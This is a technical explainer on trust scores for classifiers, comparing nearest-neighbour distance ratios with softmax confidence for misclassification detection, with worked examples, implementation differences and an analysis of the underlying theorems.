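# Trust scores: checking a classifier against its nearest training examples

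## Telling right predictions from wrong ones

A trust score is a number that estimates how much to rely on a single prediction from a trained classifier. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as chest X-rays into healthy and diseased. Even a good classifier makes mistakes, and its accuracy, an average over many inputs, does not show which predictions are wrong. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed judging each prediction by comparing the input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class.

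A low trust score could be a reason to pass a decision from the classifier to a human operator, or to move a case up the operator's queue. Scores could also be used to monitor a classifier after deployment, when its inputs may drift away from the training data. Passing decisions to a person works only if wrong predictions tend to score lower than right ones. Researchers study this requirement as misclassification detection, also called failure prediction or failure detection.

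### What the classifier already reports

A neural network classifier ends in a row of raw numbers, one per class, known as logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. For class k with logit z_k,

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Softmax turns logits of 4, 2 and 1 into 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts the class with the largest value, and that value (0.84 here) is called the softmax confidence, or "maximum class probability" in some papers. It is the natural first signal of error because the network already computes it for every prediction, with no further data or training. Other classifiers have counterparts, such as the average of the trees' class probabilities in a random forest.

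Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested how well softmax confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network got about 5% of the test images wrong. A randomly chosen right prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. Softmax confidence is still hard to improve on. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained another network on the same photographs and found that this figure was 92% for softmax confidence and 82% for the distance to the centre of the predicted class, though from a single training run. On medical images, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, found no score that consistently beat softmax confidence.

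However, softmax confidence can be badly misleading when read as a probability. The wrong CIFAR-10 predictions in Hendrycks and Gimpel's test had an average confidence of 80%, and a classifier of handwritten digits labeled pure random noise with 91% confidence. This is partly due to the exponential. In the example above, raising the top logit from 4 to 5 increases the confidence from 0.84 to 0.94.

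### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of a hundred predictions made at 90% confidence, ninety should be correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. They found that the large networks of the time were overconfident, unlike the smaller ones of a decade before. One reason they give is that a network that already gets nearly every training example right can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident.

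Ranking, unlike calibration, depends only on whether wrong predictions score lower than right ones. Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, where six are right with a confidence of 0.99 and four are wrong with a confidence of 0.95. Calibration is very poor, since none of the predictions made at 95% is right. But the ranking is perfect, and a cut-off at 0.97 catches all four errors without flagging any right predictions. If all ten predictions had a confidence of 0.6 instead, calibration would be perfect, but the score would be useless for finding the errors.

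Bernhardt and colleagues make the same point with a simulation of 10,000 predictions. One model's confidence equals its true chance of being right, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A second model predicts the same labels and ranks the predictions in the same order, but its confidence values all lie between 0.9 and 1. The first model's calibration error is 0.02 and the second's is 0.45, yet both separate right from wrong predictions equally well.

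When a score is used to decide which cases to hand to a person, what matters is how well it ranks them. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that one can pick a cut-off on a validation set, for instance one that sets aside a fifth of the cases, without reading the score as a probability. This matters for the trust score because it is a ratio of distances with no upper limit, and its calibration can't be assessed until someone maps it to a probability.

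Repairing calibration mostly does not repair the ranking of predictions by confidence. Any adjustment that preserves the order of the confidences leaves the ranking unchanged. Temperature scaling, the most common repair, divides all logits by one constant before the softmax. With two classes, this cannot change the order of predictions. Bernhardt and colleagues state this for temperature scaling in general, but with more classes the order can change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) reports experiments in which temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking.

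*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which changing the temperature reverses which of two predictions is more confident. Image A has probabilities 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and image B has 0.40 for one class and 0.20 for each of the others, so A starts out more confident. A temperature of 0.3, which sharpens the probabilities, raises A's confidence to 0.59 and B's to 0.77, because only A has a close runner-up. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) argues that such swaps affect a vanishingly small set of inputs, those whose confidences are equal at some temperature. This argument is weak because the point of equality only marks the temperature at which a pair swaps, and many pairs could swap before the chosen temperature is reached. Experimental results are a better reason to expect little from temperature scaling.

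Rounding can also spoil a ranking by softmax confidence. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, very high confidences round to exactly 1, and predictions tied at 1 can't be ranked against each other. Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, a type of image network. Their model classified almost 99% of the test images correctly. The chance that a right prediction outscored a wrong one was 86% in 32-bit arithmetic and 95% in 64-bit. A comparison that overlooks this rounding unfairly favors other scores over softmax confidence.

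### Measuring a ranking

Ten invented predictions, seven right and three wrong, illustrate the usual measures. They are sorted by confidence. For each prediction, coverage is the share of the ten accepted if the cut-off falls just below its confidence, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted.

| Confidence | Outcome | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
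| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.92 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.90 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.85 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.80 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

**AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. The list has seven right predictions and three wrong ones, which form 21 pairs. Three right predictions score above the error at 0.92, six above the error at 0.70 and all seven above the error at 0.55, for a total of 16 of the 21 pairs, or 76%. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 50%. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the cut-off moves.

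**The false-positive rate at a fixed true-positive rate** is one point on that curve. With right predictions as the positives, the true-positive rate is the share of right predictions that the cut-off accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong predictions it accepts. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) fixes the true-positive rate at 95%, and Bernhardt and colleagues use 80%. In the list, accepting at least 80% of the right predictions means accepting six of the seven. This puts the cut-off at 0.80, which also accepts one error in three. Accepting at least 95% means accepting all seven, so the cut-off drops to 0.60 and accepts two errors in three.

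**AUPR-Error** treats the wrong predictions as the cases to find, starting from the bottom of the list. The first prediction there is an error, so precision, the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, is 1. The next error comes third (precision 2/3) and the last comes seventh (3/7). The average of the three precisions, the usual approximation to the area under the precision-recall curve, is 0.70. The chance level is the error rate, which is 0.30 here and varies between classifiers. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, AUPR-Error is 43% on CIFAR-10 and 62% on CIFAR-100, a harder version with a hundred classes, while AUROC falls from 93% to 87%. AUPR-Error rose even though the ranking got worse, because errors were four times as common.

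**The risk-coverage curve** plots the last two columns of the table against each other. It shows the operator what fraction of the classifier's answers will be wrong if it keeps a given share of the cases. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risks. It is 0.153 for this list, and lower is better. A perfect ordering of the same ten predictions would give 0.065, and a random one would give 0.30 on average. The excess AURC is the measured value minus the best attainable one.

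AURC and AUROC can lead to different conclusions even for a single classifier. Moving the errors from places 4, 8 and 10 in the list to places 3, 9 and 10 leaves AUROC at 16 out of 21 but worsens AURC from 0.153 to 0.174. An error near the top counts more heavily in AURC because it raises the error rate at every cut-off below it.

Researchers disagree about which measure should decide a comparison. Bernhardt and colleagues avoid risk-coverage curves because a more accurate classifier gets a better curve even if its confidence ranks no better. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under that curve (AURC) because it does reflect accuracy. Some methods retrain the classifier, and a method that adds easily spotted errors can raise its AUROC while making the whole system worse. Both points are right, but they apply to different comparisons. The trust score leaves the classifier unchanged, so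 comparing it with the same network's softmax confidence involves one fixed set of errors, and accuracy cannot favor either score.

Papers differ in which predictions they count as positive, so anyone comparing their numbers should check. Gogulapati treats errors as positive and reverses every score so that higher means more likely wrong, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* treats right predictions as positive, and Hendrycks and Gimpel report both versions. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it changes the other measures. For the toy list, the precision-recall area is 0.70 with errors as positives, against a chance level of 0.30, and 0.90 with right predictions as positives, against a chance level of 0.70. The false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate is 67% with right predictions as positives and 57% with errors as positives, because catching all three errors also flags four of the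 seven right predictions.

### Wrong, unfamiliar or ambiguous

All of these measures concern whether a prediction is wrong, which is easy to confuse with whether the input is unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, uses "misclassification detection" only for errors on inputs from the training distribution, and "out-of-distribution detection" only for inputs from outside it. Monitoring a deployed model for drift is closer to out-of-distribution detection, while a rule for referring cases to a person has to catch errors on both kinds of input.

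*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) explains that a novelty detector can reject a correct prediction because the input is unfamiliar, and can miss a wrong one because the input closely resembles the training data. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate how unfamiliar inputs differ with a classifier that separates apes from bears. The classifier may still correctly label an ape of a breed missing from its training set, but any label it gives a photograph of a house number will be wrong because the photograph shows neither animal.

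Classifiers also do not reliably give low confidence to kinds of input they were not trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-dog classifier shown a picture of an aeroplane. If the picture happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it as one or the other, because its training did not require it to recognise things that are neither.

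Some errors are unavoidable because the input doesn't determine the answer. If a hundred patients have scans that look the same and sixty of them have the disease, the Bayes-optimal classifier, which achieves the highest possible accuracy by always picking the most probable class given the input, labels all of them diseased and is wrong forty times. Rabanser and Papernot count this unavoidable error separately from ranking error when they analyse why real scores fall short of a perfect ordering. Ambiguity also limits how high AUROC can be. In Bernhardt and colleagues' simulation, the calibrated model's confidence was the exact probability of being right, but its AUROC was only 0.82 because whether each prediction was right still depended partly on chance.

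Jiang and colleagues prove a guarantee about the trust score's relation to agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier. They note that the guarantee does not cover predicting misclassification, only showing when a classifier is making an unreasonable decision. Labelling those hundred scans healthy would be unreasonable in this sense, but labelling them diseased would be reasonable, so a high trust score for the diseased label would fit the theorem even with forty patients misdiagnosed. A calibrated softmax confidence in that label would be 0.6.

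## How the trust score is computed

Computing a trust score requires labelled examples (usually the training data), a way to measure distance between inputs, and the label the classifier predicted. The method doesn't use the classifier's confidence or internal workings, so it works even for a classifier that returns only labels. Jiang and colleagues split the computation into Algorithm 1, which runs once and discards the most isolated training points of each class, and Algorithm 2, which runs for every prediction and divides one distance by another.

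### Discarding isolated points

The distance from an input to a class is the distance to the closest training point of that class, so a single mislabelled or unusual example can change it greatly. Algorithm 1 is meant to remove such examples by keeping only the denser parts of each class.

Jiang and colleagues first define the ideal result. Let f be the probability density of a class, and let λ_α be the density level for which a fraction α of the class's probability lies where f is at most λ_α. The high-density set is the region where f is at least λ_α. Nobody knows f in practice, so Algorithm 1 estimates this region from the training points. For a class with n of them, it takes three steps:

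1. For each point x, find r_k(x), the radius of the smallest ball around x that contains at least k of the class's points. The point x counts as one of the k.
2. Find the cut-off ε, the smallest radius for which at most αn of the points have a larger one.
3. Keep the points with r_k(x) ≤ ε and discard the rest.

The radius can stand in for density because of a standard estimate,

f_k(x) = k / (n · v_D · r_k(x)^D),

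where D is the number of dimensions and v_D is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Everything on the right except r_k(x) is the same for all points of the class. Sorting the points from largest radius to smallest therefore sorts them from lowest estimated density to highest, and the algorithm never has to compute the density itself.

In an example with k = 2 and α = 0.2, class A has training points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9, and class B has them at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. Each point counts as its own first neighbor, so its radius for k = 2 is the distance to the nearest other point of the same class.

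| Class | Points | Radii | Cut-off ε | Points kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 |

With five points in each class and α = 0.2, at most one point per class may lie above the cut-off. In class A, the cut-off excludes the point at 9, whose nearest neighbour in the class is six units away. It excludes no points from class B, because all five have a radius of 1 and a cut-off low enough to exclude one would exclude them all.

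The algorithm filters each class separately, which is why it removes the point at 9. The point's close neighbour at 10 doesn't count because it belongs to class B. Like this point, an isolated labelling error tends to be close to many points of another class and far from those that share its label.

### Dividing the distances

Algorithm 2 takes an input x and the class h(x) that the classifier predicts for it. It measures the distance from x to the filtered points of every class, picks the nearest class other than h(x), and returns

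ξ(h, x) = (distance from x to the nearest other class) / (distance from x to the predicted class).

Suppose the classifier predicts A for a test point at 8.5. Without filtering, the nearest A point is at 9, half a unit away, and the nearest B point is at 10, 1.5 units away, so the score is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3. After filtering, the nearest A point is at 3, and the score falls to 1.5 / 5.5 = 0.27.

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. If the trust score is above 1, the predicted class is closer to the input than any other class, so a nearest-neighbour classifier using the filtered training data would predict the same label. If the score is below 1, another class is closer, and the nearest-neighbour classifier would predict a different label. The further the score is from 1, the clearer the agreement or disagreement between the two classifiers.

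Whether 0.27 is a better score than 3 depends on whether the point at 9 is labelled correctly. If it isn't, the low score is a useful warning. But if class A has a small second cluster near 9 and the training set happened to include only one of its members, filtering has removed the best evidence for a correct prediction. The radii are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to distinguish them.

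### What the ratio hides

The trust score is one distance divided by another, so it depends only on their relative size. The table below gives the trust scores of several inputs, with distances measured to the filtered data.

| Input | Predicted class | Distance to predicted class | Distance to other class | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | B | 0.5 | 9.5 | 19 |
| 8 | B | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
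| 6.5 | B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 20 | B | 6 | 17 | 2.83 |
| 25 | B | 11 | 22 | 2 |
| 1000 | B | 986 | 997 | 1.01 |

The input at 1000 is unlike anything in the training data, yet its score is almost the same as that of 6.5, which lies midway between the classes. This happens in any number of dimensions, as the triangle inequality shows. Let P be the filtered points of the predicted class and Q those of the nearest other class. The Hausdorff distance between them, d_H, is the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. Let p be the point of P closest to x. One way to get from x to Q is to go to p first and then on to the point of Q nearest to p, so

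d(x, Q) ≤ d(x, P) + d(p, Q) ≤ d(x, P) + d_H.

The same argument with P and Q swapped gives d(x, P) ≤ d(x, Q) + d_H. The two distances therefore differ by at most d_H, and dividing by d(x, P) gives

|ξ − 1| ≤ d_H / d(x, P).

In the example, the B point farthest from class A is 14, at a distance of 11, and the A point farthest from class B is 0, at a distance of 10. d_H is the larger of these distances, 11, so at 1000 the score can differ from 1 by at most 11/986, or 0.011, and it differs by exactly that much. With more than two classes, the nearest other class can change from input to input, but the bound holds for every input if d_H is the largest Hausdorff distance between the predicted class and any other.

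The bound also limits how far an input with a high score can be from the predicted class. An input with a score of t, for t above 1, must lie within d_H / (t − 1) of that class. An input assigned to class B with a score of 2 must therefore lie within 11 units of the class, and the input at 25 is exactly 11 units away. This limit is loose for a class only four units wide. Neighbouring training points in class B are one unit apart, and the input at 20 lies six units beyond the edge of the class. It still scores higher than the input at 8, which is two units from the class.

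So the trust score does not measure novelty separately from ambiguity. Very distant inputs look like borderline cases, and moderately distant ones can look safe. If scores start to fall after a classifier goes into use, an operator can't tell from the fall alone whether the new inputs lie between the known classes or far away from all of them. To distinguish the two, the operator can keep the score's denominator, the distance to the predicted class, which Algorithm 2 has already computed. This distance is 3.5 for the input at 6.5 and 986 for the input at 1000.

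The score also depends on how densely the training set covers a class. The input at 12.5 scores 19 because its nearest B point is half a unit away. If class B had a training point every 0.2 units from 10 to 14, that distance would shrink to 0.1 and the score would rise to 95, although the input would be no more typical of the class. A cut-off chosen for one training set may therefore not suit a larger one. For the same reason, where two classes overlap, the class with more examples has an advantage.

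### Choosing k and α

In Algorithm 1, the number of neighbours k determines how large a stray group must be to pass as a dense region, and α determines how many points the filter may remove. If class A had a second stray point at 9.2, then with k = 2 the points at 9 and 9.2 would each have a radius of only 0.2, the smallest in the class, and the filter would keep both. With k = 3, their radii would be 6 and 6.2, because each ball must reach the main group to include a third point. But at α = 0.2 the filter could remove only one of the six points, so it would keep the one at 9. Removing the pair requires both k = 3 and a larger α, such as 0.4.

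Raising α has a drawback too, because the filter removes a fixed share of each class, even one with no errors. Unless radii tie, α = 0.2 discards about a fifth of such a class. The discarded points come from its sparse regions, often its edges, so inputs near those edges appear farther from the class than they are.

Jiang and colleagues set k to 10 in all their experiments and choose α by cross-validation on the training set, trying negative powers of 2 (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on). They pick the α that best finds errors when the share of predictions flagged equals the classifier's error rate. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, they count how many of the lowest-scoring 10% of predictions are wrong. The filter doesn't depend on the classifier, but this way of choosing α does, so a new classifier trained on the same data may need a different α.

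They report that the score was not very sensitive to either setting. On their larger image datasets they skipped the filter, which left nothing to tune. But if the score uses only the closest point of each class, as Algorithm 2 does, a user who copies the image set-up has no protection against an isolated labelling error.

### The released code

The program that Google (2018) released for computing trust scores measures the distance to the second-closest point of each class, whereas Algorithm 2 uses the closest. The code contains no explanation for this difference. The reason may be that it allows a training point to be scored without matching itself at distance zero.

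In the worked example, Algorithm 2 without filtering gave the test point at 8.5 a score of 3. With this change, the second-closest A point is at 3 and the second-closest B point is at 11, so the unfiltered score is 2.5 / 5.5 = 0.45. Measuring to the second-closest point removes the influence of the stray point at 9, much as filtering would. Anyone comparing unfiltered trust scores therefore needs to know which distance the software uses. Seldon, a software company, keeps the second-closest point as the default in its Alibi library but lets the user change it or average over several neighbours (*Source code for alibi.confidence.trustscore*).

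Implementations also round α differently. For a class of five with α = 0.1, Algorithm 1 may remove at most half a point, so it removes none. Google's code sets the cut-off by interpolating between the sorted radii, which puts it at 4 in class A and removes the point at 9. According to its documentation, scio's *Trust*, a more recent implementation, treats α as a minimum and rounds the number of removed points up. The k neighbours include the point itself in Algorithm 1 and Google's code, but not in Seldon's code. These differences hardly matter in a class of thousands but can matter in a class of twenty.

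Google's code also offers a different filter, meant to remove training points whose neighbours disagree about the label. Jiang and colleagues mention it but did not test it. The code finds each training point's k nearest neighbours among all classes and computes the share belonging to each class. The filter can fail because it takes its cut-off from the pooled shares of all classes, including the many zeros, and keeps a point if any one of its shares reaches that cut-off. With two classes, each point's shares add up to 1, so the larger is at least a half. The cut-off can't exceed a half unless α does, so in this case the filter removes nothing for any α up to 0.5.

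The filter can even make matters worse, because the code adds a point to the filtered set once for every share that reaches the cut-off. When the cut-off is zero, every point in a two-class problem appears twice, so the second-closest point is a copy of the closest. In the worked example, turning on this filter with k = 2 and α = 0.2 moves the score at 8.5 from 0.45 back to 3.

Seldon's version avoids this fault by using only the largest share for each point and removing the fraction α of points for which it is lowest. However, it never compares the winning class with the point's own label. Suppose k is 10 and a mislabelled point lies deep inside another class. Its ten neighbours include itself, and the other nine all belong to the surrounding class, so its largest share is 0.9 and it probably stays. A correctly labelled point on the border, with five neighbours from each class, gets 0.5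 and is removed first. This filter therefore trims the boundary between classes, whereas the density filter targets isolated labelling errors. Seldon's filter also works on the whole training set at once, so it could remove every point in a small class that overlaps a larger one.

Users of all these programs need to take some care with the units of their data. Seldon's *TrustScores*, the library's guide to the method, warns that nearest-neighbour methods may not suit features with very different scales. If one feature is age in years and another is income in pounds, a £1,000 difference in income will far outweigh any difference in age, so the trust score will depend almost entirely on income unless the user rescales the features first.

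Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists Google's repository as archived, with its last change in March 2023.

### Time and memory

A trained classifier can usually run without its training data, but computing a trust score requires a search through the filtered training points for every new prediction. Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the computation to finding the k nearest neighbours of each training point for the filter and finding the closest point of each class for every test input.

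In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Jiang and colleagues had 50,000 training images, and one of the network layers they used describes each image with 512 numbers. Comparing a test image directly with all of them means going through 25.6 million numbers, which take up about 100 megabytes in 32-bit form. They reduced the 512 numbers to 20 with principal component analysis, which replaces the original features with a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation as possible. This leaves one million numbers, or 4 megabytes, and cuts the work of comparison by a factor of about 25. They report similar performance after the reduction.

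Filtering the same dataset directly would require computing about 125 million distances, since each of the ten classes has 5,000 images and every pair within a class must be compared once. The radii don't depend on α, so the distances need computing only once to try several values of α on the same data.

The Google and Seldon programs speed up the search by building a k-d tree for each class. A k-d tree splits the data repeatedly, one coordinate at a time, so that a search can skip regions too far away to contain the closest point. This saves a lot of work in few dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions the search can skip few regions and checks most of the points. Seldon lets the user set the leaf size, the number of points at which the program stops splitting and checks them all. The memory for the tree grows with the number of points divided by the leaf size, so larger leaves save memory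 but require more checking. Jiang and colleagues note that an approximate search would also work, and scio uses faiss, a library for fast similarity search.

### Earlier distance ratios

Jiang and colleagues cite work going back to C. K. Chow in 1970 on letting a classifier decline to answer, and on the trade-off between errors and rejections. They point out that most methods of this kind learn the classifier and the rejection rule together. The trust score works with a classifier that has already been trained, and the user chooses the cut-off.

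The ratio itself is also older than the trust score. Proedrou, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2002), in *Transductive Confidence Machines for Pattern Recognition*, used nearly the same quantity in an early form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that output a set of labels built to contain the true one with a stated probability. A technical report of the same title dates from June 2001, according to the software documentation in Royal Holloway's *TCMKNearestNeighbours*. Proedrou and colleagues define the strangeness of an example with label y as

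The trust score of an example is the sum of the distances to its k nearest examples with label y, divided by the sum of the distances to its k nearest examples with other labels.

They normally set k to 1. If y is the label that the classifier predicts, the strangeness is then the reciprocal of the unfiltered trust score. At 8.5 with label A, the strangeness is 0.5 / 1.5, or 1/3, and the unfiltered trust score is 3. With larger k and more than two classes, this relationship can fail, because the denominator of the strangeness pools the neighbours from all other classes, while the trust score is based on one other class at a time. Jiang and colleagues do not cite this work.

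Proedrou and colleagues use the ratio to classify inputs rather than to check a separate classifier. Their method tries every possible label on the new input, recomputes the strangeness of all the examples with the new one included, and gives each label a p-value, the share of examples that are at least as strange as the new one. In the worked example without filtering, when the input at 8.5 is given label A, five of the eleven examples (including the input itself) are at least as strange as it is, so the p-value is 5/11, or 0.45. For label B, it is 2/11, or 0.18. The method predicts A, the label with the larger p-value. It reports a confidence of 0.82, one minus the second-largest p-value, and a "credibility" of 0.45, the largest p-value. Ranking the examples by strangeness turns an unbounded ratio into a number between 0 and 1 whose meaning doesn't depend on the scale of the data.

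They tested the method on images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, with 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. The method misclassified 4.29% of the test digits, the same share as an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier. At a confidence level of 99%, it narrowed the answer to a single label for almost 95% of the test digits.

*Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) presents the same ratio as one of several measures of strangeness and explains that low credibility can mean the input is unlike the training set, such as a letter shown to a system trained on digits. With this ratio, low credibility is harder to interpret. By the bound above, a very distant input has a ratio close to 1 whatever label it gets. Its p-value is then roughly the share of training examples that lie closer to another class than to their own. The paper gives a nearest-neighbour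 error rate of 2.2% on the postal digits, so a distant image would get a credibility of around 2%. A digit midway between two classes would get about the same, because the ratio discards absolute distance and ranking does not restore it.

Researchers also arrived at the ratio in open-set recognition, where a classifier must reject inputs from classes missing from its training data. Some methods reject an input that is too far from every known class. The survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) gives the example of Bendale and Boult's Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm, which measures the distance to the average of each class. Júnior and colleagues' open-set nearest-neighbour classifier instead divides the distance to the closest training point by the distance to the closest point of a different class, and labels the input "unknown" if the ratio is above a threshold between 0 and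 1. With two classes and no filtering, this ratio equals the trust score or its reciprocal, whichever is smaller.

Distant inputs have ratios close to 1, which helps for this purpose because the classifier then rejects them along with the ambiguous ones. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) reports Júnior and colleagues' finding that a threshold on the ratio seems to work better than one on the similarity itself. The same paper criticises the method for relying on just two training points, which makes it vulnerable to outliers such as the stray point at 9. Density filtering is one way to address this. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) adopts a version with K neighbours per side instead of one. It sets the threshold by modelling the distribution of unusually large ratios, so the user can choose how often the classifier mistakenly rejects an input from a known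 class.

As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues also test a similar ratio between the distances to the closest and second-closest classes. It doesn't use the classifier's prediction, so it can show that an input is ambiguous but not that the classifier has picked the less likely class. For the unfiltered input at 8.5, the trust score would be 3 if the classifier chose A and 1/3 if it chose B, while the baseline would be the same either way.

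Two later open-set methods differ in how much weight they give absolute distance. *Open-Set Recognition with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (2020) compares a threshold on the distance to the nearest cluster centre with a threshold on that distance divided by the average distance to the other centres. The plain distance treats all directions from a centre alike, while the ratio is stricter in the space between centres, where the paper argues mistakes are most likely. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) computes a rejection score by multiplying the distance to a class centre by a factor that is small when that class is much closer than the others. An input therefore gets a low score only if it is close to a class centre both in absolute terms and relative to the other classes.

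## What the theorem guarantees and what it leaves out

Jiang and colleagues prove four theorems about the trust score. Theorems 1 to 3 bound the filter's error in finding the dense part of a class. Theorem 4 combines this bound with an assumption about the classes to show that a prediction with a high enough trust score agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, and that one with a low enough score disagrees with it.

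### The true high-density set

The filter is meant to estimate the true high-density set of a class, H = {x : f(x) ≥ λ_α}, where f is the class's density and the threshold λ_α is set so that H leaves out a fraction α of the class's probability. Statisticians call this a level set. For example, the land above 500 metres is a level set of altitude.

For example, suppose a class has density f(x) = 1 − |x| between −1 and 1. The region where the density is at most λ has probability λ², so λ_α is the square root of α. For α = 0.04, λ_α is 0.2, and the high-density set is the interval from −0.8 to 0.8.

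The theorems measure the filter's error by the Hausdorff distance between H and the points the filter keeps, so stray points outside H and gaps inside it both count. If H runs from −0.8 to 0.8 and the kept points span it with gaps of 0.1, the error is 0.05, half a gap. If the filter also keeps a stray point at 0.95, the error rises to 0.15.

A common alternative to the Hausdorff distance is the volume of the region where two sets differ. Singh, Scott and Nowak (2009), in *Adaptive Hausdorff estimation of density level sets*, point out that this volume measures average closeness, so an estimate can do well on it and still be far off in places. This makes it unsuitable for the trust score, because a single stray point can change the distance to a class. The Hausdorff distance limits that change. If it is at most ε, the distances from any input to the two sets differ by at most ε.

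The proofs also need the density to cross the level λ_α cleanly. Near the boundary of H, it must satisfy

c · (distance to the boundary)^β ≤ |λ_α − f(x)| ≤ C · (distance to the boundary)^β

for some positive constants c, C and β. In the triangle, the density changes in proportion to the distance, so β is 1. A larger β means a flatter density near the boundary, which makes the boundary harder to locate. With the constants set to 1, an error of 0.01 in the estimated density moves the boundary by 0.01 if β is 1 and by 0.1 if β is 2.

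Singh and colleagues use the distance to the boundary of H in their version of the condition. Jiang and colleagues print it with the distance to H itself, which is zero everywhere inside H. Read literally, their condition would force the density to be constant just inside the boundary and would exclude even the triangle. Their proof needs the distance to the boundary, so this looks like a slip.

They also require that H is nowhere arbitrarily thin. A small ball of radius r around any point of H must have a volume of at least ρ·r^D inside H, for some constant ρ. (The printed condition leaves out "inside H", without which every ball meets it.)

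### Data that fill the space

Theorem 1 covers a class whose n training points are spread through all D dimensions. If k lies between about log n and n^(2β/(2β+D)), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

Hausdorff error ≤ C · (n^(−1/2D) + (log n)^(1/2β) · k^(−1/2β)).

The constant C depends on the density and on δ, the accepted chance of failure, but not on n. If k is as large as the theorem allows, the error is at most on the order of n^(−1/2D) or n^(−1/(2β+D)), whichever is larger, ignoring logarithmic factors.

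The experiments instead kept k at 10. When k is fixed, the term in the bound that contains k does not shrink as the amount of data increases. For β = 1, this term is the square root of (log n)/10, which is 0.92 for a class of 5,000 points and grows slowly with n.

The term n^(−1/2D) comes from not knowing the level λ_α. The filter removes a fraction α of the sample, which by chance differs from a fraction α of the distribution by around 1/√n. The proof then bounds the thickness of a strip along the boundary that holds only 1/√n of the probability. A strip of thickness t has a volume of at least the order of t^D, so setting t^D equal to 1/√n gives t = n^(−1/2D).

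This step is very loose. A strip along the whole boundary has a volume roughly equal to its thickness t times the boundary's area. Around a disc of radius 1, a strip 0.01 thick has an area of about 0.063, whereas 0.01² is only 0.0001. If the proof used a volume proportional to t, the thickness would be of order n^(−1/2), and in two or more dimensions the slower rate n^(−1/(2β+D)) would determine the bound. So the term n^(−1/2D) seems to come from the proof rather than the problem.

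A known lower bound is consistent with this reading. Singh and colleagues show that no method can beat the rate (n/log n)^(−1/(2β+D)) on every density that meets conditions like those above. This matches the n^(−1/(2β+D)) in Theorem 1 apart from logarithmic factors.

The table gives both rates for n = 50,000 and β = 1, ignoring constants.

| Dimension D | n^(−1/2D), from Theorem 1 | Data needed to halve it | n^(−1/(2+D)), the worst-case limit | Data needed to halve it |
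|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 16 times as much | 0.07 | 16 times as much |
| 20 | 0.76 | 10^12 times | 0.61 | 4 million times |
| 3,072 | 0.998 | 10^1,849 times | 0.996 | 10^925 times |

These figures show how much each expression has fallen since n = 1, not actual distances, because the constants are unknown. The last row is for raw colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with three values per pixel, where 50,000 examples lower the proved rate by 0.2%. The sharper rate is a real improvement at D = 20 but makes no practical difference for raw images.

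The n in the theorem is the number of points in a single class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the proved rate at D = 20 is 0.81, rather than the 0.76 that all 50,000 images would give.

### Data with fewer degrees of freedom

Photographs of a cup on a turntable may each contain thousands of pixel values, but only the cup's angle changes between them. The photographs therefore lie on a curve in a space with thousands of dimensions. A curve, a surface, or a higher-dimensional equivalent is called a manifold. Its dimension d (here 1) is the intrinsic dimension of the data, and the number of values in each photograph, D, is the ambient dimension.

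Theorem 2 applies when the training points of a class lie exactly on a d-dimensional manifold. The manifold must be smooth, have no edge, and not bend too sharply or come too close to itself, and the density must stay above some positive value everywhere on it. Under these conditions, d replaces the ambient dimension D in the rate, and the leading term becomes n^(−1/2d).

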